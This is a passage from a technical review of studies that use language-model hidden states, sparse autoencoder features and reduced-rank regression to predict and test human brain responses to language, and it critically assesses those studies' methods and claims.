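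In the prefrontal cortex, where much less is known about which patches respond to which topics, the researchers laid out a grid of small candidate regions, kept those with high stability scores, and wrote stories for them. In the second participant, 47 of 73 candidates responded significantly to their own paragraphs, as did 21 of 128 in the third. Both counts are well above what chance would produce after correction for multiple tests, but most of the third participant's candidates did not respond significantly, even though the researchers had selected them for stability.

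Some of the successful patches had very narrow explanations. One responded to reported dialogue, with words such as "said" and "told", another to clock times, and another to measurements such as "50 feet". Patches with these explanations appeared in similar places in both people, so they are less likely to be flukes. They could still respond to something broader, such as precise numbers in general.

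The researchers also located the five areas of the language network in two people and looked for text that would raise activity in one area but not in the other four. Here they found none. The areas' responses to the different topics were also more alike than those of 94% of random pairs of similarly sized regions in the second participant, and 99% in the third. The researchers take this as strong support for the view that the five areas do the same thing.

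Failing to find differences among the five areas is informative only if the method would have detected them. It can separate regions with similar preferences, as it did with the place areas, though not every time. But GPT-4's explanations are nearly all topics, and the stories are all fluent prose, so they probably wouldn't reveal a difference in how the areas respond to surprising text, like the one Lepori, Kay and Tuckute found between the frontal and temporal areas. The result is therefore good evidence that the five areas don't specialize in different topics, but weak evidence that they play the same role in processing a sentence.

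Within each person, the five areas responded similarly to the various topics, but the two people's patterns differed considerably. This is puzzling because one would expect more agreement if the network has a common function. The mismatch could be due to noise or real individual differences, and two people are too few to tell.

### One explanation among several

The method gives each voxel a single explanation, which is often not enough, because a voxel contains many neurons and they probably don't all respond to the same thing. The researchers tested this by picking, from the 606 yes/no questions, the one that best predicted each voxel and comparing it with the full model. The single question did about half as well, and the full model was better for 79% of voxels.

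The researchers also tried to confirm two explanations for the same voxel, using eight voxels in each of two people. Usually they could confirm only one. They attribute this to the method's summaries of each voxel's top phrases, which tend to capture the strongest theme and miss or garble the others.

A confirmed explanation may still be wrong. A paragraph about preparing food also mentions kitchens, hands, tools, heat and steps done in order, and the voxel could be responding to any of these. *From Activation to Causality*, by Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, raises the same problem for vision. It argues that a strong response to a concept does not establish that a brain region represents it, because related visual or semantic cues may be responsible. The researchers generate controlled images to separate these possibilities.

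Generative causal testing can do something similar with text. In one test, the researchers chose pairs of voxels with unrelated explanations and wrote one paragraph for the first, one for both together, and one for the second. Each voxel generally responded to its own topic, whatever else the paragraph contained. In another test, they told an LLM to write about relationships without the dialogue and introspection that usually accompany them. The resulting brain maps differed from those for the related topics and were fairly consistent between people. A similar experiment could compare cooking with assembling furniture, which also involves tools, hands and ordered steps.

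The breadth of the category a voxel responds to is also uncertain. The researchers doubt that anyone has a brain area for birthdays, and suggest that the voxel with that explanation may respond to social gatherings more generally. They also acknowledge that another encoding model could yield a different, equally valid explanation. A comparison with other voxels assigned the same explanations shows some of this vagueness. Those voxels also responded to the paragraphs, but slightly less than the original targets (0.14 standard deviations against 0.19). The likely reason is that the instructions to GPT-4 included example phrases from the target voxel's encoding model, so the stories tested somewhat more than the two or three words of the explanation.

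These results all come from three people, whose data differed in quality and amount. The first participant moved more in the scanner and had encoding models about half as accurate as the others'. The third read two stories in the single-voxel test, compared with the second participant's six. The match between the whole-brain maps and those from the older word-based model was significant in the second participant but not in the third.

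### Experiments without a scanner

Scanning is slow and expensive, so it would be convenient to predict brain responses without it. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) present TRIBE v2, a neural network that predicts fMRI responses to video, sound and text. They trained it on about 450 hours of recordings from 25 people and tested it on 695 others. For new people, its predictions were closer to the group's average response than most individuals' own recordings were.

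Researchers can therefore run an experiment entirely in simulation. D'Ascoli and colleagues gave TRIBE v2 the materials from classic studies, such as sentences and lists of unconnected words, and compared its predicted brain maps with maps from earlier scans. The predicted maps reproduced many known results, including a stronger left-sided response to sentences than to word lists.

Those successes show that TRIBE v2 has learned a lot about how brains respond and could be very useful for deciding which experiments to run. But the researchers could check the simulations only because someone had already done the scans. For a new claim, such as a prefrontal patch that responds to clock times, a simulation is another prediction. The encoding models in generative causal testing predicted a driving score of 1.38 for the "surprise" voxel, but the measured score was −0.14. TRIBE v2 might have done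 better, but it would not have been a fully independent check, because its training data include the same collection of story recordings that generative causal testing relies on.

To simulate brain responses, TRIBE v2 passes a text model's hidden states through its own large nonlinear network, which can compute properties of the text that the original LLM did not represent explicitly. Its accurate predictions are therefore even weaker evidence about what the LLM represents than those of a linear encoding model.

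### The language model's part in the result

In generative causal testing, LLaMA and OPT supplied hidden states for the encoding models, and GPT-4 summarized the phrases and wrote the stories. The scans can confirm an explanation of what a brain area responds to, but not the LLMs' part in the method, since handwritten paragraphs would have tested the explanation just as well. The researchers recommend the story-writing step to anyone who already has a hypothesis to test.

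The food voxel's score of 0.60 supports the claim that text about food preparation raises this voxel's activity in the brain. LLaMA's hidden states must also contain some information about food, or the regression could not have led to that explanation. LLaMA probably uses this information, since knowing that a passage is about cooking helps predict its next word. But that is a guess based on how LLMs learn, and the brain scans don't test it.

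In one side experiment, the researchers intervened directly on an LLM. They fitted new encoding models for the eight known brain regions to the hidden states of LLaMA-3 70B, a larger and later model. As LLaMA-3 wrote a story, they shifted its hidden state before each token in the direction of a region's encoding model weights, to test whether the text would move toward what that region responds to. They scored the output with the original LLaMA-based encoding model, not with new scans.

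For the second participant, stronger pushes raised the predicted response until the text broke down and LLaMA-3 began repeating the same token. For the third participant, the pushes did not raise the prediction, even though that person's new encoding models were more accurate (r = 0.145 against 0.106). The researchers concluded that the method had exploited peculiarities of LLaMA-3 that did not carry over to the original encoding model.

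The second participant's result is some evidence that a direction found with brain data can influence what an LLM writes in roughly the expected way. It doesn't show that LLaMA-3 relies on that direction when its hidden state is left unaltered. A large change can move the hidden state well outside its normal range, where the LLM may respond to a direction that ordinarily has no effect on its output. Smaller changes, within the range that real sentences produce, would be more informative, especially if compared with changes of the same size in random directions. This needs to be tested for each direction, because for the third participant, more accurate prediction of the brain came with less control over the text.

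## Sparse model features that predict brain responses

The encoding models in both closed-loop experiments were hard to interpret. Their weights apply to the units of a hidden state, and a single unit usually responds to many unrelated things, so a large weight on one unit explains very little. Tuckute and colleagues had to survey thousands of people to find out what their driving sentences had in common, and generative causal testing relied on GPT-4 to summarize phrases. In June 2026, Lepori and colleagues tried using a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the hidden states in more interpretable terms before fitting the regression.

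### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on an LLM's hidden states, leaving the LLM unchanged. Its encoder turns a hidden state h into a much longer list of features, f, nearly all of which are zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild h from the few active features:

f = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

Here σ sets all but the strongest features to zero. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to bring the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible. Each feature has a direction in the space of hidden states, and ĥ adds up the directions of the active features, plus the constant c. To work out what a feature stands for, researchers look at the passages that activate it most.

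The pressure to use few features can leave a feature at zero even when its concept is present. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0) for "scenery", (0, 1) for "people" and (0.6, 0.8) for "people at the seaside". A sentence about swimmers has the hidden state (3, 4). The SAE could rebuild it as 3 × scenery + 4 × people, but 5 × people at the seaside gives the same result with one active feature instead of two, so the "people" feature stays at zero.

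*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) gives a real example from a small LLM trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the matching feature no longer responded to "Lily" because a separate feature did.

Their remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. It puts the features in a fixed order and requires the early ones to rebuild the hidden state without help from the later ones. Training minimizes

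Σ ‖h − ĥₘ‖²

where ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features only, and the sum runs over several values of m. In the SAE that Lepori and colleagues used, these are 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768. If "scenery" and "people" come first in the invented example, they have to take the values 3 and 4 for the swimmers, which leaves the seaside feature nothing to add.

Early features therefore tend to capture general, common information, and later ones capture finer detail. Bussmann and colleagues tested this with features for the first letter of a word. Specific features fired in place of general ones at a rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 in a standard SAE. The model still reconstructed 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the standard SAE.

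### From 32,768 features to about 18

Lepori and colleagues reused the recordings from Tuckute's 2025 follow-up study, in which eight people each heard the 200 sentences three times in a 7-tesla scanner. This scanner gives cleaner data than the 3-tesla scanner in Tuckute and colleagues' original experiment. Lepori and colleagues kept the left-hemisphere voxels that responded consistently across the three repetitions.

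Lepori and colleagues used gemma-2-2b, a small Google model that anyone can download, and took its hidden states at layer 12 of 26, each a list of 2,304 numbers. The Matryoshka SAE came from *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* (Chanin, Dulka, Garriga-Alonso and Lin, 2025). It has about 40 active features per token and reconstructs roughly 73% of the variance at that layer. Lepori and colleagues averaged each feature over the tokens of a sentence, then added the sentence's average surprisal as another predictor.

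That gives nearly 33,000 predictors for 200 sentences. For each voxel, the researchers first kept the 8,000 features that best predicted its responses individually, then reduced these with a method called LASSO. Like ridge regression, LASSO puts a price on large weights, but it charges for their absolute size:

Σ (measured response − w · f)² + α (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Ridge regression penalizes the square of each weight, so shrinking a weight from 0.1 to zero barely reduces the penalty, and weak predictors keep small weights. LASSO penalizes the absolute value, so the penalty falls at a constant rate as a weight shrinks to zero, and weak predictors drop out. The researchers then refitted the surviving features with ridge regression. They included surprisal in every refitted model, which let them compare each result with a model that had surprisal alone. They selected and refitted the features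 on four fifths of the sentences and tested the predictions on the rest.

LASSO kept an average of about 18 features per voxel, and these predicted responses about as well as the original hidden states. They outperformed several earlier sets of interpretable features, including the answers to 29 yes/no questions about each sentence.

The researchers also applied LASSO to the original hidden states, and it kept a similar number of units to predict responses in the language areas. With only 160 sentences to learn from, a regression can't support many predictors of any kind. So selecting 18 features doesn't show that the brain tracks 18 things, or that the SAE found a more compact description than the hidden state. The SAE's advantage is that its features are easier to name.

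### Surprisal in frontal areas, content in temporal ones

Lepori and colleagues picked 20 voxels per person from each end of the two response patterns in Tuckute's follow-up, sentence difficulty and abstractness. For the voxels that responded most to hard sentences, surprisal alone predicted responses as well as surprisal plus LLM features. For the voxels that responded most to abstract or concrete sentences, adding the features improved the predictions considerably.

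This result is more a check on the method than a discovery. The researchers selected these voxels by their responses to the same 200 sentences, so the "hard" voxels were almost certain to follow surprisal.

The results for the five language areas are more informative because a separate localizer task identified their voxels. Surprisal did relatively well in the three frontal areas. The SAE features and the original hidden states each brought a significant improvement in both temporal areas, but neither did in the middle frontal gyrus, one of the frontal areas.

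The ordering was the same in two other datasets: scans of the five people who read Tuckute and colleagues' 1,000 baseline sentences, and scans of people listening to nine five-minute stories. In all three datasets, LLM features improved on surprisal least in the middle frontal gyrus and most in the anterior temporal area. This is one of the study's firmest results because the datasets differ in their participants, their texts and whether people read or listened. The gain in the middle frontal gyrus may not be exactly zero, since a small one could easily go undetected with eight people.

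In the middle frontal gyrus, surprisal, a single number computed from the LLM's output, predicts responses about as well as the LLM's hidden states do. So accurate predictions there are not evidence of shared internal features, and the case for shared features has to come mostly from the temporal areas. The missing closed-loop experiment could be refined by adding sentences chosen by surprisal alone. We would expect those sentences to drive the frontal areas nearly as well as sentences chosen from hidden states, and the temporal areas less well.

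The same features seem to matter in each area, but they add more in some areas than in others. When Lepori and colleagues used the features selected for one voxel to predict other voxels, the features did about as well in other language areas (0.50, as a fraction of the noise ceiling) as in the same area (0.51). This fits with generative causal testing, in which no topic raised responses in one language area without the other four. Differences between people were larger, with features carrying over to other voxels in the same person at 0.61 and to voxels in other people at 0.49.

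### Scenery, emotions and a feature that counts tokens

Across the language network, the regressions selected 828 different features at least once. A few appeared in all eight people and in a large share of voxels. The table lists some of these. "Abstract voxels" are those that respond more strongly to abstract sentences.

| Feature | Text that activates it most | Role in the predictions |
|---|---|---|
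| 79, scenery | Locations and scenes, such as a car crashing into a ditch | Lowers the predicted response in 156 of 160 abstract voxels |
| 40, emotions | Informal talk about feelings and relationships | Raises it in 144 of 160 abstract voxels |
| 94, people | Public figures taking part in events | Lowers it in abstract voxels |
| 389, questions | Questions about ideas or existence | Raises it in abstract voxels |
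| 44 and 71, token count | The first token of a text | Common throughout the language network |

The result for scenery agrees with the surveys in Tuckute and colleagues' experiment, where sentences about places and sentences that were easy to picture produced weaker responses. A similar property emerged from the SAE without human ratings. Feature 94 lowers the response of abstract voxels but is not a reliable predictor for concrete ones, so the two groups do not simply respond in opposite ways.

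The list of common features is fairly stable. When the researchers split the sentences in half and repeated the analysis, 11 of the top 15 features were the same. The features selected for a single voxel were much less stable. If each half had selected 18 features for a voxel, the reported overlap would mean that only six or seven appeared in both sets. It is therefore safer to say that scenery matters to abstract voxels as a group than to describe any one voxel by its own 18 features.

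Features 44 and 71 are easy to misinterpret. They activate only on the first token of a text, but the researchers averaged each feature over the whole sentence. If a feature's value is 12 on the first token, its average is 1.5 for a sentence of eight tokens and 1.0 for a sentence of twelve. All 200 sentences have the same number of words, so the token count mostly reflects how many rare words the LLM had to split into pieces. Rare words make a sentence harder, and the language network responds to that difficulty.

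One of the two most common predictors in the language network (the other is scenery) works because it tracks token count. The averaging step creates that information, so Gemma's feature need not represent it. Researchers can thus read a property out of an LLM's numbers that predicts brain responses but that the feature does not encode.

Lepori and colleagues analysed existing recordings. They did not use an SAE feature to choose or write new sentences and then scan people to see whether the brain responded as predicted. The names in the table are therefore hypotheses, as "food preparation" was before researchers tested it with stories written by GPT-4. A closed-loop test of feature 79 could use sentences that differ in how strongly they activate it but match in surprisal, token count and how easy they are to picture. Lepori and colleagues suggest experiments of this general kind as future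 work.

### Voxels that respond to people

Some voxels responded reliably to the sentences but followed neither of the two main patterns. Lepori and colleagues took the 20 in each person least related to either pattern. Neither surprisal nor the LLM's features predicted most of them well, with an average score of about 0.1 of the noise ceiling. But 32 of the 160 formed a group in which the features selected for one voxel also predicted the others. These voxels responded more to sentences about relationships, emotions and people doing things, and to possessive pronouns such as "his" and "their".

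The researchers held this profile of ten features fixed and searched for it in 1,490 more left-hemisphere voxels, regardless of their location. They found it in five of the eight people. Of the 178 voxels in those five people that closely matched the profile, 143 (80%) were in a zone around the left temporoparietal junction that other researchers had linked to reasoning about other people's thoughts. Among voxels that the same ten features predicted well, but with a different pattern of positive and negative weights, 20 of 86 (23%) were in that zone.

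Because the search didn't use anatomy, the location is good evidence that the profile picks out something real. But neighbouring voxels share much of their signal, so the 178 voxels are closer to five independent observations than to 178. The participants also didn't do a task to locate the areas they use for thinking about other minds, and the zone is an average from other people. In the other three people, the profile may be absent or the data may be too weak to show it. Most of these voxels lie beside the language network, not in it, which fits Tuckute and colleagues' finding that ratings of how much a sentence concerned people's thoughts did not improve predictions of the network's responses.

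### Whether the most general features carry the prediction

The study's central claim is that the first, most general features in the Matryoshka SAE matter most for predicting the language network's responses. The first 128 make up only 0.4% of the total, but the regressions selected from them far more often than their number would suggest. They also predicted responses better than any of the four later groups, and better than the other 32,640 features combined. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the brain's match with Gemma depends on the LLM's main, widely used features rather than idiosyncratic details, and that this is a deeper correspondence than prediction accuracy alone would show.

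If this is right, it answers part of the worry about encoding models. The regression could draw on any of 32,768 features, but it mostly used the ones that contribute most to reconstructing the hidden state, rather than obscure ones that hardly matter to the LLM.

However, differences in how often features are active could produce the same result. The first features are also the most frequently active, and a feature that is active in only three of 200 sentences gives a regression little data to fit. Lepori and colleagues checked for this and found that each of the five groups contains 37 to 51 features that are active in at least 50 sentences, so the later groups do not lack usable features.

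But those features are much harder to find in the later groups. They make up 45 of the 122 features that are ever active in the first group, but only 37 of 5,921 in the last. With thousands of candidates and only 160 training sentences, many features will match a voxel's responses by chance, and LASSO will select some of them. A fairer comparison would draw the same number of features from each group, matched for how often they are active and how much they vary.

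Averaging over the sentence may favour general features too. It divides the value of a feature that is active on only one token of a twelve-token sentence by twelve, but does not reduce the value of a feature that is equally active on every token. If the features kept their original scale in the regression, LASSO would tend to exclude the diluted ones, because they would need larger weights, which LASSO penalises.

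The story recordings, which contain about 45 minutes of connected speech, partly address the concern about the small set of sentences. The researchers averaged features over two-second windows, and the general features were again selected most often and predicted responses best. But these recordings make another problem worse, because they give only one response per language area, averaged over people.

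General features may predict fMRI responses best only because fMRI is coarse. If some of the neurons in a voxel respond to dogs, some to ditches and some to parks, the voxel as a whole will respond to something like outdoor scenes, and a general feature will predict it best even though no neuron represents anything so general. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that if the LLM's general features had been irrelevant to the brain, they could have failed to predict even a coarse signal. The result was therefore not guaranteed, but it leaves open whether the brain relies on general features or the scanner blurs the fine ones. Another complication is that *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (Paris and Finn, 2026) found that the directions that best predict the brain are not the ones along which hidden states vary most.

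### Whether the features belong to the LLM

Lepori and colleagues argue that common criticisms of SAEs, such as doubts about whether an LLM uses the features, don't affect their method, because it only needs interpretable predictors. This is true of their conclusions about the brain, since a scenery feature that predicts a voxel is a useful clue to what the voxel responds to, wherever the feature came from. But the claim of a deeper correspondence between the brain and the LLM requires features that Gemma itself uses.

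SAEs don't reliably learn the same features each time they are trained. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. In one large SAE for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating SAE features as a useful way to break down hidden states rather than as a list of the features the LLM uses.

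General features probably reappear more often than that figure suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and compared features that nearly always reappeared with features that almost never did. The stable features were active more than twice as often. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions far more than removing unstable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. The first 128 features of a Matryoshka SAE are likely to be mostly stable, which supports Lepori and colleagues' reading, though this evidence is indirect because it comes from standard SAEs trained on GPT-2.

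A stable feature can still be a blend of several properties. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an SAE with too few features mixes correlated properties, because a blend reconstructs the hidden state better than a pure feature would. In one simulation, an SAE had a single feature to describe two properties, one of which occurred only alongside the other. The feature pointed mainly at the more common property but included about a quarter as much of the rarer one. In SAEs for layer 12 of gemma-2-2b, the layer that Lepori and colleagues used, mixing was much worse at widths of 4,096 features and below. Matryoshka SAEs are especially prone to mixing because their first features have to work as a very narrow SAE. The "scenery" feature may therefore include traces of many specific things that occur in scenes, and some of the general features' success may come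 from detail mixed into them.

A plausible name for a feature is also weak evidence. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose key parts were fixed at random values or kept close to their random starting point. These restricted versions scored 0.87 on a standard measure of how well people or programs can interpret the features, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They came equally close on tests of finding and editing concepts in the LLM. In simulated data with known features that varied widely in frequency, three of the four SAE types tested, including Matryoshka, recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

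Running the brain predictions with one of these partly random SAEs would be a good control. If it predicted voxels just as well and its first features were also the best predictors, we would learn little from the result about Gemma's own features. Even if the trained SAE predicted voxels clearly better, researchers would still have to alter the scenery feature inside Gemma to learn whether Gemma uses it.

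### Other studies of individual features

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, trained SAEs on GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B and used their features to predict brain responses in eight people who had listened to about six hours of stories. GPT-4 sorted the features into types such as semantic, syntactic and lexical, and two people checked a sample. At the best layer of GPT-2 XL, the semantic features alone reached r = 0.285, which is 94% of the 0.304 reached by all features together. An equal number of randomly chosen features reached 0.198. Semantic features therefore matter most, but the relevant information is widely spread, since a random selection still gives almost two thirds of the full correlation.

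Guo and colleagues also used earlier brain studies to predict which kinds of meaning each region would respond to, such as concrete content in posterior temporal cortex and emotion in anterior temporal cortex. The results broadly matched, but some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. Switching off the semantic features reportedly lowered the explained variance by 0.14, although the full model explained only 0.092. The paper reports seven significant pairings of meaning and region but lists eight. We put more weight on the general finding that semantic features predict well than on the detailed map. The brain regressions also didn't include surprisal as a separate predictor, so they can't confirm the split between frontal and temporal areas.

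Electrodes can record the timing of brain responses. In the workshop paper *Back to the Feature*, Kleinman and Goldstein (2026) used SAE features and LASSO to predict recordings from the surface of the brain as people listened to a story. When they analysed the raw units of the hidden states, brain regions and time windows looked much alike. With SAE features, they found different sets for a temporal and a frontal region, and for the periods before and after a word began. Lepori and colleagues, using fMRI, found nearly the same features useful in all five language areas. The two results may be compatible, because fMRI adds up several seconds of activity and would merge features that matter at different moments.

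All these methods start from the LLM's features and test which ones predict brain responses, so they can't find anything that the brain represents but the LLM doesn't. *Crosscoders Identify Shared or Specific Features* (2026) instead learns a single set of sparse features that has to reconstruct both the LLM's hidden states and the brain's responses. It then labels each feature as shared or specific to one side, based on how much the feature contributes to each. In recordings of people listening to stories, language about the body, family and action tended to be specific to the brain, while colloquial expressions tended to be specific to the LLM. This seems to conflict slightly with Lepori and colleagues' data, where feature 40, which responds to informal talk about emotions, is one of the most widely shared predictors. The brain may be responding to the emotion rather than the informality,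 and new sentences that vary one without the other could test this.

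## How much of a model's representation the brain prediction uses

Lepori and colleagues concluded that the brain's match with Gemma depends on the LLM's most general features. In October 2026, Paris and Finn studied a similar question without sparse autoencoders, and their result seems to conflict with that conclusion. They looked for the smallest set of directions in a hidden state that predicts brain responses as well as the whole hidden state does, which they call the brain-predictive subspace. This subspace contained very few directions, and they did not match the directions along which hidden states vary most.

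### Two ways to shrink a hidden state

A hidden state of 1,600 numbers is a point in a space with 1,600 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a particular mix of the 1,600 units. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the points are most spread out. With each h measured from the average, the first direction is the v of length 1 that maximizes

Σ (v · h)²

where the sum runs over all the words or sentences. The second direction maximizes the same sum among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. Keeping the first k directions replaces h with k numbers, and no other k directions give a more accurate linear reconstruction of h. PCA never looks at the brain recordings.

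Reduced-rank regression (RRR) does. In an ordinary encoding model, the weights for each voxel or electrode, written side by side, form the columns of a table W, and the predicted responses are Wᵀh. RRR makes all the predictions pass through the same k numbers:

predicted responses = Bᵀ(Aᵀh)

The k columns of A are directions in the space of hidden states, and B converts a hidden state's positions along them into a prediction for each voxel. To find A, Paris and Finn fit an ordinary ridge regression with weights W. They find the k patterns across voxels, Vₖ, that account for the most variation in the regression's predictions, and set A = WVₖ. They then reduce each hidden state to its k positions along the columns of A and fit a new ridge regression on those positions.

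The two methods can give completely different answers. Suppose an LLM has two units, one that separates questions from statements and one that separates concrete sentences from abstract ones.

| Sentence | Hidden state h | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Does he own a dog?" | (10, 1) | 0.5 | −1 |
| "Does he hold a view?" | (10, −1) | −0.5 | 1 |
| "He owns a dog." | (−10, 1) | 0.5 | −1 |
| "He holds a view." | (−10, −1) | −0.5 | 1 |

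The first unit has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, so the first principal component is (1, 0) and accounts for 99% of the variance. This component doesn't help predict voxel 1's response, because both questions have the value 10 on it, but voxel 1 responds to one with 0.5 and to the other with −0.5. The best prediction from the component is therefore always zero.

Without a penalty, ordinary regression gives voxel 1 the weights (0, 0.5) and voxel 2 the weights (0, −1). The predictions for voxel 2 are always −2 times those for voxel 1, so RRR finds a single direction, (0, 1), that predicts both voxels perfectly.

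With only one voxel, RRR never needs more than one direction, because the weights w are themselves a direction. In this sense, Tuckute and colleagues' prediction of the language network's average response used one direction in a 1,600-dimensional space. The number of directions RRR needs therefore depends on both the LLM and how many different response patterns the recordings contain.

### About 20 directions instead of hundreds

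Paris and Finn used three sets of recordings. In the first, nine patients with 1,330 electrodes between them listened to a half-hour podcast. In the second, three patients with depth electrodes watched the film *Cars 2*, and in the third, eight people listened to stories in an fMRI scanner. The researchers took hidden states from five trained models (GPT-2, GPT2-XL, GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and RoBERTa-large), at five depths in each. For comparison, they added a GPT-2 with random weights and GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same 300 numbers in every context.

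They roughly doubled the number of directions at each step and recorded how many it took for accuracy on held-out text to reach 99% of its peak. To keep a few well-predicted electrodes from deciding the result, they required accuracy to reach that threshold at five percentiles across electrodes, from the 10th to the 90th.

RRR reached that level of prediction with 1–3% of the dimensions, which for GPT2-XL would be 16 to 48. On the podcast data it needed 20 dimensions on average, whereas PCA generally needed hundreds. The reduced RRR models often predicted responses better than the full hidden states did. PCA did not improve prediction in this way, so the gain seems to come from discarding directions irrelevant to the brain rather than from compression in general.

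The 1–3% is a share of directions, not units, and a single direction can draw on all 1,600 units. Learning language does not explain the small number, because it was also small for the GPT-2 with random weights. Paris and Finn leave open what sets the limit. The recordings may be too coarse to contain more than a few dozen distinguishable patterns, or the hidden states may lack other information that the recordings contain.

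RRR uses the brain responses to choose its directions, so we would expect it to need fewer than PCA. How many fewer depends on the strict 99% threshold. When Paris and Finn accepted a lower percentage of the peak, RRR still needed fewer directions, but its advantage was smaller. The leading principal components may therefore provide most of the accuracy, and the hundreds after them only the last few percent.

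Poorly predicted electrodes and voxels can also raise the number of directions required. The researchers ignored any percentile whose accuracy never rose above r = 0.005, which is reasonable because accuracy that low is practically noise. Without this rule, the number rose by about 1,000 for some layers.

### New listeners and new texts

Paris and Finn tested whether the brain-predictive directions only reflected the quirks of a few people's recordings, which would make them of little interest. They left out one person at a time, found the directions using everyone else's data, and fitted new weights from those directions to the left-out person's responses.

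A few dozen directions again gave nearly full accuracy. For the podcast and the fMRI stories, other people's directions were about as efficient as the person's own, and sometimes more so. The gap was larger for *Cars 2*, perhaps because only two other people were left to learn the directions from. The podcast result is fairly impressive because the electrodes were in different places in each patient. All the listeners in a dataset heard the same words, however, so the test shows that the directions carry over to new brains but not whether they carry over to new language.

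The researchers took directions found in one dataset and used them in another, again fitting new weights. The transferred directions were less efficient than ones found in the target dataset, but more efficient than transferred principal components in all six pairings.

Differences between the texts explain some of the loss. Principal components also worked less well when they were computed on another dataset, and because PCA uses no brain data, that drop must come from the texts. Comparisons with a larger drop for PCA tended to have a larger drop for RRR too (r = 0.58 over 184 comparisons). The rest of the RRR drop could come from differences in the recording method, the data processing or the participants.

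### Sentence position, concreteness and volume

To find out what information the brain-predictive (RRR) directions carry, Paris and Finn tried to recover 34 properties of the words, such as length, part of speech and emotional tone, from these directions and from an equal number of principal components (not all properties were available for every dataset). If a property is easier to recover from the RRR directions than from the principal components, selecting directions that predict the brain favours that property or something correlated with it.

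A word's position in its sentence and entropy, which measures how uncertain GPT-2 is about the next word, were easier to recover from the RRR directions in all three datasets. Concreteness was easier to recover only in the fMRI data. This fits Lepori and colleagues' fMRI results, in which features for scenery and emotions helped to predict voxels that respond to concrete or abstract sentences. It also suggests that those results may not hold for electrode recordings.

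The two electrode datasets favoured similar properties overall (r = 0.70), but neither resembled the fMRI data (r = −0.11 and −0.12). Paris and Finn take this as a sign that RRR picks up something real about each kind of measurement. How they processed the data may also contribute to this pattern, because they aligned both sets of electrode recordings to the start of each word but fitted the fMRI data to the scanner's slower timing.

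The most instructive property is volume, meaning how loud the audio was just after a word began. It was easier to recover from the RRR directions than from the principal components, even though the LLMs received only a transcript. Paris and Finn attribute this to the directions preserving features of the text that correlate with loudness. For example, speakers often lower their voices toward the end of a sentence, so a direction that tracks sentence position also helps predict volume. If an electrode responds to sound, the regression will give weight to that direction even if the electrode does not respond to grammar.

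Sound is an unusually clear example of a property that researchers can read out of an LLM's representations even though the LLM has no access to it. Both closed-loop experiments avoided this problem by having people read the new texts. But written text has its own correlated properties, and most of them are much harder to rule out than sound.

### Two meanings of a model's main features

The general features in Lepori and colleagues' result are the first 128 in their Matryoshka SAE. Training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction from those features, and PCA minimizes the same kind of error. If the general features predict the brain best, the leading principal components should predict it well too, but Paris and Finn's results seem to contradict this.

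Comparing the sizes removes much of the conflict. The directions of 128 features can span up to 128 of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma's hidden state, or 5.6%. Twenty or even 50 brain-predictive directions could all lie within that space without being the directions with the most variance. The cutoff for "general" is also a choice. In the SAE that Bussmann and colleagues trained for the same layer, the first group had 2,048 features, which can span up to 89% of the hidden state's dimensions.

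Features can also be general without accounting for much variance. The SAE that Lepori and colleagues used comes from *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, which explains that narrow groups were chosen to make the LLM's most frequent features easier to study. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examined features that are active on more than 10% of tokens in the same LLM. One pair of opposing features captured most of the first principal component, but the others mostly pointed away from the top five components. The paper did not use Matryoshka SAEs, so the first 128 features of the SAE that Lepori and colleagues used could behave differently. Still, this is direct evidence that frequent features in Gemma do not necessarily account for much variance.

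The studies also select features differently. Lepori and colleagues used LASSO, which uses the brain data to pick the useful features from a group. Paris and Finn had to take principal components in order. Suppose a voxel follows only the 3rd, 40th and 110th components. LASSO could choose those three from the first 128 and predict the voxel well, and we would conclude that the leading components account for the prediction. Taking components in order would require 110 dimensions to include all three, and we would conclude that the components fit the brain badly.

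Averaging over words can change which direction has the most variance. Lepori and colleagues averaged over each sentence, whereas Paris and Finn analysed the electrode data word by word. For example, one property might change independently from word to word with a variance of 12, while another stays constant within a sentence and has a variance of 2 between sentences. The first has more variance word by word, but averaging over 12 words reduces its variance to 1, so the second becomes the main one. An fMRI response that builds up over several seconds would probably follow the second property, so it would match the LLM's main direction only in a sentence-level analysis.

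Averaging over whole sentences can't be the full explanation, because Lepori and colleagues got the same result for stories, using two-second windows. But those windows still combine several words, and Paris and Finn found the gap between RRR and PCA in fMRI data too.

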